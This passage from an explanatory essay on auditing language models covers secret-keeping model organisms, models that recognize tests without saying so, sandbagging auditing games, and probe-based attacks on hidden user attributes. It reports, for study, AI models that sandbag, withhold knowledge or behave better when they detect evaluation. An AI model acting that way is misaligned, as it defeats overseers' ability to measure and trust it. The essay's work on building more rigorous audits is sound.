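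A plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in nearly all the vectors the oracle trained on but was irrelevant to the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Another possibility is that the oracle inherited the secret-keeping model's training not to say "leaf". The paper describes the oracle as a copy of that model in one place, but as an addition to the original Qwen3-8B in another.

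Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their probes on the secret-keeping models' vectors may have learned to recognize each trained model instead of its secret word, and the probes inside the oracles may have done the same. Either way, an auditor who relied on the specially trained oracle could conclude that a model has no secret when a general oracle would have found it.

### Recognizing a test without saying so

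Developers test a model before release to learn how it would behave in ordinary use. The results can mislead them if the model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it. Some models write that they may be in a test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that this model does so significantly more often than its predecessors. A model may also represent the possibility of a test internally and never mention it, and then developers can find out only by examining its vectors.

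Anthropic looked for such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that features related to testing became active more often as training went on, and they then changed the model's vectors along those features to see how this affected its behavior.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method, which the company began using in 2026, for training Claude to explain its own vectors in sentences. As Dubach (2026) explains in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, one copy of the model turns a vector into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know in advance what the vector means. But an explanation can contain a false detail that barely affects the reconstruction. Dubach notes that the explanations sound like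 an inner monologue partly because of the examples Anthropic used to start the training. An explanation such as "this is probably a test" is another model's translation of a vector, so it needs support from other evidence.

The most detailed figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* Anthropic published in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that readings of the model's internals suggested it considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The summary also gives a breakdown by conversational turn.

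| Sign that the model recognized a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Statement in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of turns, but in 96% of those turns the transcript contained no mention of a test.

The same table allows a rough check on the internal readings. In 1.1% of turns, the model wrote that it might be in a test, so there is little doubt that it represented the possibility. Yet the internal readings gave clear signs in only about a quarter of those turns, or 0.3% of all turns. The tool may have read vectors from the wrong moments, or the researchers may have set a strict standard for a clear sign. In either case, the 6.5% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the table cannot show how many of the internal signs were false alarms. Anthropic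 judged that the overall rate was low enough, together with other evidence, to give it a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

Comparing benchmark transcripts with real conversations helps estimate false alarms. Dubach reports that the explanations mentioned a test in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's chat service. If the tool produced these mentions at random, the two rates would be similar. But software repair also differs from ordinary chat in subject and format, so real programming sessions would be a better comparison.

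These rates don't measure whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. To find out, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations related to testing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the model's system card. Some kinds of misbehavior increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions and helping with misuse, while results on other tests changed little. In ordinary use, the model may therefore be somewhat more willing to assist with misuse than the normal tests suggest.

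The card's other explanation is that assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. Suppressing the representations involved would then weaken a safeguard that also works on real requests. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to check. One way would be to see whether the same representations become active during real attempts at misuse.

The suppression was also incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that it reduced how often the model mentioned a test but had much less effect on its unstated recognition of tests. If the model still represented the test after the intervention, the modest change in its behavior may understate how much recognizing a test affects what it does.

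## What carries over from speaker privacy to frontier models

Suppose a chat model's replies include the claim that it cannot infer a user's gender, but its advice suggests that it can. An auditor could test this claim much as speaker-privacy researchers test anonymized speech, by inviting several attackers to recover the user's gender and judging the model by the most successful one.

### A protocol for language models

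The speech tests suggest six steps.

1. Name the fact and its base rate. "The gender that the user reported" can be tested, but "what the model thinks of the user" is too vague. The base rate shows what an attacker could score by always giving the most common answer.
2. State the attacker's goal, access, data and effort. A failure after an afternoon of prompting means less than a failure after a month of work with the model's weights.
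3. Retrain the attacker on the model under test. An attacker built for another model may fail only because the two models encode the fact differently.
4. Include one model known to hold the fact and one known to lack it. Attackers who miss the fact in the first are too weak, and attackers who find it in the second are exploiting a flaw in the test.
5. Have several independent teams attack. Choose the best attacker on one set of examples, then report its score on another set, with a margin of error. Otherwise the luckiest attacker may win and its score will be too high.
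6. Reopen the contest when methods improve. The Attacker Challenge showed how much a verdict can change when only the attackers do.

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because a model trained to have a hidden property may not have it. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behavior at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the original model's, after allowing for sampling error. Only seven of the 13 passed. Without this check, an attacker could be faulted for missing a behavior that the model barely had.

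A planted secret can also be too easy to find. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to withhold security flaws in code when a weaker reviewer would probably miss them. They argue that such a model must resist attempts to extract what it knows, since success against an easy target is weak evidence that a method will work on harder ones. The model must also keep the knowledge, because otherwise a failure to extract it is no evidence that the method is weak. Their final model reported none of the withheld flaws under any of the prompting methods they tried, but its hidden reasoning still described them about as often as the original model's did.

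### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks auditors to test its chat model, which answers "I can't tell" when users ask what gender it thinks they are. The auditors recruit 1,200 users, half women and half men, who each report their gender and share one conversation that does not state it. The attackers train on 600 of the conversations. The auditors use another 200 to choose the best attacker and keep the last 400 for the final test. Each team has two weeks and can read the model's vectors and fine-tune a copy of the model.

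For the controls, the auditors flip a coin to assign a gender to each conversation. They give one copy of the model the assigned gender in a hidden instruction, with an order not to reveal it. They confirm that this copy uses the information by asking it questions whose answers depend on gender, as Cywiński and colleagues did with their secret-keeping models. A second copy receives only the conversation, which contains no information about the coin flip. The attackers try to recover the assigned gender from both copies, and the user's real gender from the model under test. The auditors also compare the results with those of a simple classifier that sees only the words of the conversation.

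| Attacker | Copy told the assigned gender | Copy not told | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pre-started reply | 86% | 51% | 61% |
| Linear probe on the vectors | 98% | 49% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 97% | 52% | 74% |
| Words only | 51% | 51% | 70% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, and the auditors count "I can't tell" as a guess. The scores for the copy that was not told are all within about five points of 50%, which is the margin of error, so the test has no obvious flaw. The probe did best on the 200 selection conversations, so its score is the one to report. It is correct for 304 of the 400 test users, or 76%, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 80%.

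Most of this accuracy is available without the model, since the words alone give 70%. Both attackers judged the same 400 people, so the auditors can look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose only the probe was right about 60 users and only the word classifier was right about 36. The difference is 24 users, or 6 points, and its standard error is

√(60 + 36 − 24²/400) / 400 ≈ 2.4 points.

The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 points, so some information is probably easier to read from the model's vectors than from the words.

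Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes expressing such results as a share of the possible improvement:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the result, and the ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the full input. The ceiling is unknown here, but setting it to 100% gives U = (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20. This is a cautious figure because a lower ceiling would raise U.

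To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditors shift its vectors along the probe's direction from "man" to "woman". Suppose this changes 30% of its answers about diet and health, while an equally large shift in a random direction changes 3%. In that case, the model's advice depends on something closely related to the user's gender.

The denial may still not be a lie. Someone with weak evidence can honestly say "I can't tell", and when the auditors start the reply for the model, its own guesses are right only 61% of the time. The auditors could fairly report that a guess based on the model's vectors is right about three times in four, that the model's advice partly depends on this information, and that its answer to users leaves this out.

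Comparing probes with a classifier given only the words matters in real studies too. Garg reexamined a 2024 study by Chen and others, in which probes predicted users' gender from the vectors of Llama-2-Chat with 94% accuracy. A classifier given only the words was 92% accurate, with an interval of 89% to 94%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text contained many clues to those attributes. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes.

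Inferring facts about users is harder from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested the chat model Kimi on this task. Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes for which Kimi beat always guessing the most common answer. Linear probes on two smaller models generally beat simple baselines, but only in some of the later layers.

### What the auditor can reach

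*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a model, including the ability to fine-tune it. The paper also describes two forms of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives only some internal information, such as vectors or the probabilities of possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the model, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

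| Speech attacker | Closest access to a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant: does not know about the alteration | Black-box: asks standard questions | The speech attacker starts with a trained speaker model, while someone asking questions may have no comparable tool |
| Lazy-informed: has the anonymization system but does not retrain | Black-box and outside-the-box: knows how the developer taught the model to withhold information, and adapts the prompts | The speech attacker can run the system on any recording, but reading about a training method does not reproduce its effects |
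| Semi-informed: retrains on the system's output | Grey-box or white-box: trains probes on the vectors or fine-tunes a copy | The speech attacker can make plenty of labeled data, while a hidden fact may have no labels |
| Informed: also knows the choices made for the user | White-box and outside-the-box: also knows what the developer trained into this model | The model makes no separate choice for each user, and an auditor who has seen the training data may already know the fact |

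The attacker levels in speech privacy rank how much an attacker knows about the way the speech was altered, while the forms of access to a frontier model describe which parts of the system an auditor can examine. So an auditor can have a model's full weights and still know less about what to look for than an "ignorant" speech attacker does.

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples. They write that there would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way if a classifier could not tell from the model's vectors whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. But a model's vectors usually preserve its input, including the user's claim, so a classifier will nearly always succeed even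 if the model ignores politics. An auditor with white-box access can learn more by changing the vectors and seeing whether the answers change.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, since it carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but not to rely on them alone to find out what a model withholds.

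Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or inviting them to work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem.

Outside access still depends on what developers choose to allow, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that it is often limited to black-box queries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that combine black-box, grey-box and white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. A semi-informed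 test needs at least the middle level.

It also needs time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is little time to build controls, retrain several attackers and investigate surprising results.

### Facts without labels

Speech researchers work with a familiar list of attributes and have recorded answers to check against. The most important facts inside a frontier model may not be on any list or have recorded answers. People cannot label examples of a strategy they do not understand or set a base rate for a fact they have not thought of.

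The best reply is that training on checkable facts may carry over to facts that can't be checked, which is the hope behind the reporter in the vault example. Garg's analysis of a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark gives some support for this. Probes trained to separate true from false comparisons of numbers also classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 49%, no better than chance. The wording could not have carried over, so the probes had found something more general.

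But such transfer is unreliable. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements were right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in one Llama-2 model and 55% of the time in a larger one. The 7% result means the probe had learned something that reverses when the wording changes. Someone without labels wouldn't notice that the answers needed flipping and would believe them.

Planted facts have a similar limitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied models that hide their abilities and found that the relevant direction in the vectors depended on how the hiding had come about, not on what the model was hiding. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction. A detector that works on facts planted by fine-tuning may therefore miss a fact that a model learned to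 hide in some other way.

The protocol works best for facts that auditors can specify and for which some correct answers are recorded, such as a user's gender or whether a model has seen a particular document. For facts that nobody has specified, auditors need open-ended investigations like those in AuditBench. The protocol can measure only how often those investigations find planted examples.

### Facts computed only when needed

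Every recording contains a voice, so a speech encoder receives information about the speaker's identity with every input, but a language model may not infer a user's gender until a question calls for it. A probe could therefore find no sign of gender during a conversation about spreadsheets, even though the model would infer it if the user then asked for medical advice.

Auditors can respond by giving the model a task that requires the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, a user mentions a detail such as enjoying lifting heavy weights, then asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them, which has a gender field the model must fill in. Chen and others' probes for gender were 94% accurate on vectors read after a prompt that asked about the user, and 91% accurate on vectors read at the end of the user's own message.

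The prompt may lead the model to make an inference it would not otherwise have made. Auditors should therefore report both readings, because the later one shows what the model can infer and the earlier one is closer to what it had already inferred. The small gap in Chen and others' results does not show which kind of knowledge the model had, since the words alone predicted gender about as well at either point.

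### Models that recognize a test

A language model might respond differently when it is being tested, whereas an anonymization system processes a recording the same way whether or not an attacker will hear it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A fixed set of questions underestimated this ability by up to 0.08 for some models, so the researchers chose the best questions for each model separately. This is another reason to tailor the attacker to the model under test.

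The problem already affects audits. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test. The paper also cites Knecht and others, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. That finding is reassuring about the models and situations studied, but it does not cover a model that recognizes a test without saying so.

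For facts about users, auditors can largely avoid the problem by using real conversations. In the worked example, the auditors run past conversations through the model and read the vectors, so nothing in the model's input looks like a test until they ask it a question. This does not help with rare or dangerous situations, which real conversations seldom contain.

Auditors can also treat a model's recognition of a test as an attribute to recover. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could detect this recognition in all six open-weight models in the study, with a best AUC above 0.7 in each. An auditor could then check whether a model reveals less when the probe's score is high. However, a probe with an AUC of 0.7 makes many errors, and it may partly detect the style of test questions instead of the model's recognition of them.

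### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that someone could recover the information, but if an attack fails, another attacker might still succeed. Speech researchers have the same problem, but they can compare many attackers on the same data, while only a few auditors may get to test a frontier model, for a few days.

Controls make a failure more informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model holds a certain fact, and the attackers find 90% of similar planted facts without ever reporting one that is absent. If they find nothing, the chance that the model holds the fact falls to

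(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

If the attackers find only half of the planted facts, the figure falls to about 18%. Both figures assume that the real fact is as easy to find as the planted ones. If the attackers can find only facts that are easy to find, their results would make the auditor far too confident.

Another response is to test the model with stronger attacks than it will face in use. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to designing a building for loads several times greater than it will carry. Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower limit on what it could do, because a better prompt may exist. An attacker who can also change the model's vectors or weights should usually recover more.

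One study attacked 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology. Five attacks searched for effective prompts, and six modified the model. One version scored 24% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 70% for the original model. The best prompt attack raised its score to 38%, and the best modification raised it to 71%. An auditor who could only write prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

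On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 versions. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might reveal, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since it recovered less on five versions. All 65 versions came from one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

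As with other fine-tuning tests, the training might have taught the model the knowledge instead of eliciting it. But a single training step often recovered much of it, and one step is unlikely to teach that much. Speech attackers rarely have this problem, because training on other people's voices cannot reveal who a particular caller is.

### Blinded auditing games

The most realistic way to test auditors is to have them investigate models without knowing the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made them.

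After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors judged one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and cleared one that was underperforming. With 80 more hours and permission to train, they were right about two. They caught the underperforming model they had missed and cleared one of the harmless ones, but lost confidence in their one earlier correct answer.

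The auditors put a 95% chance on one of the harmless models underperforming, though it was their own trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated some of these probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers. Even so, people who expect to find hidden abilities can easily see signs of them in an ordinary weak model, and a test can only reveal this error if it includes models that aren't hiding anything.

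Training on one correct worked answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The auditors had run out of time, so the researchers discovered this for one of the models only after the game. But the same training also improved some harmless models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

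A blinded game can show that particular auditors, with particular tools, failed to find something that was there. It also guards against hindsight. Several methods looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but the researchers warn that these results are weak evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods.

Five models are too few to estimate a success rate. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or fewer right 19% of the time. The outcome also depends on what the first team hides and how hard it tries to hide it. In an earlier game, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four blinded teams found a planted objective. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the first team tried to fool the auditors. This is a fair way to test an audit of a dishonest developer, but it may make the auditors' task harder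 than finding a fault that arose by accident.

### Better attackers and real people

A probe that reveals what a model encodes about its users also reveals facts about those users. Someone with stored conversations and a copy of an open model could use a published probe to sort people by gender, health or religion. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies people from ordinary text. Using pseudonymous profiles and conversations, it identified Hacker News users and participants in an Anthropic interview study with high precision, matching work that would take a skilled investigator hours.

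Auditors can reduce this risk by testing on planted facts where possible and by using real conversations only with the users' consent. Publishing every trained attacker would help others improve on the result, but it would also make the attackers easier to misuse. The organizers could instead keep the test conversations private and run the submitted attackers themselves, so that teams can compete without receiving anyone's data.
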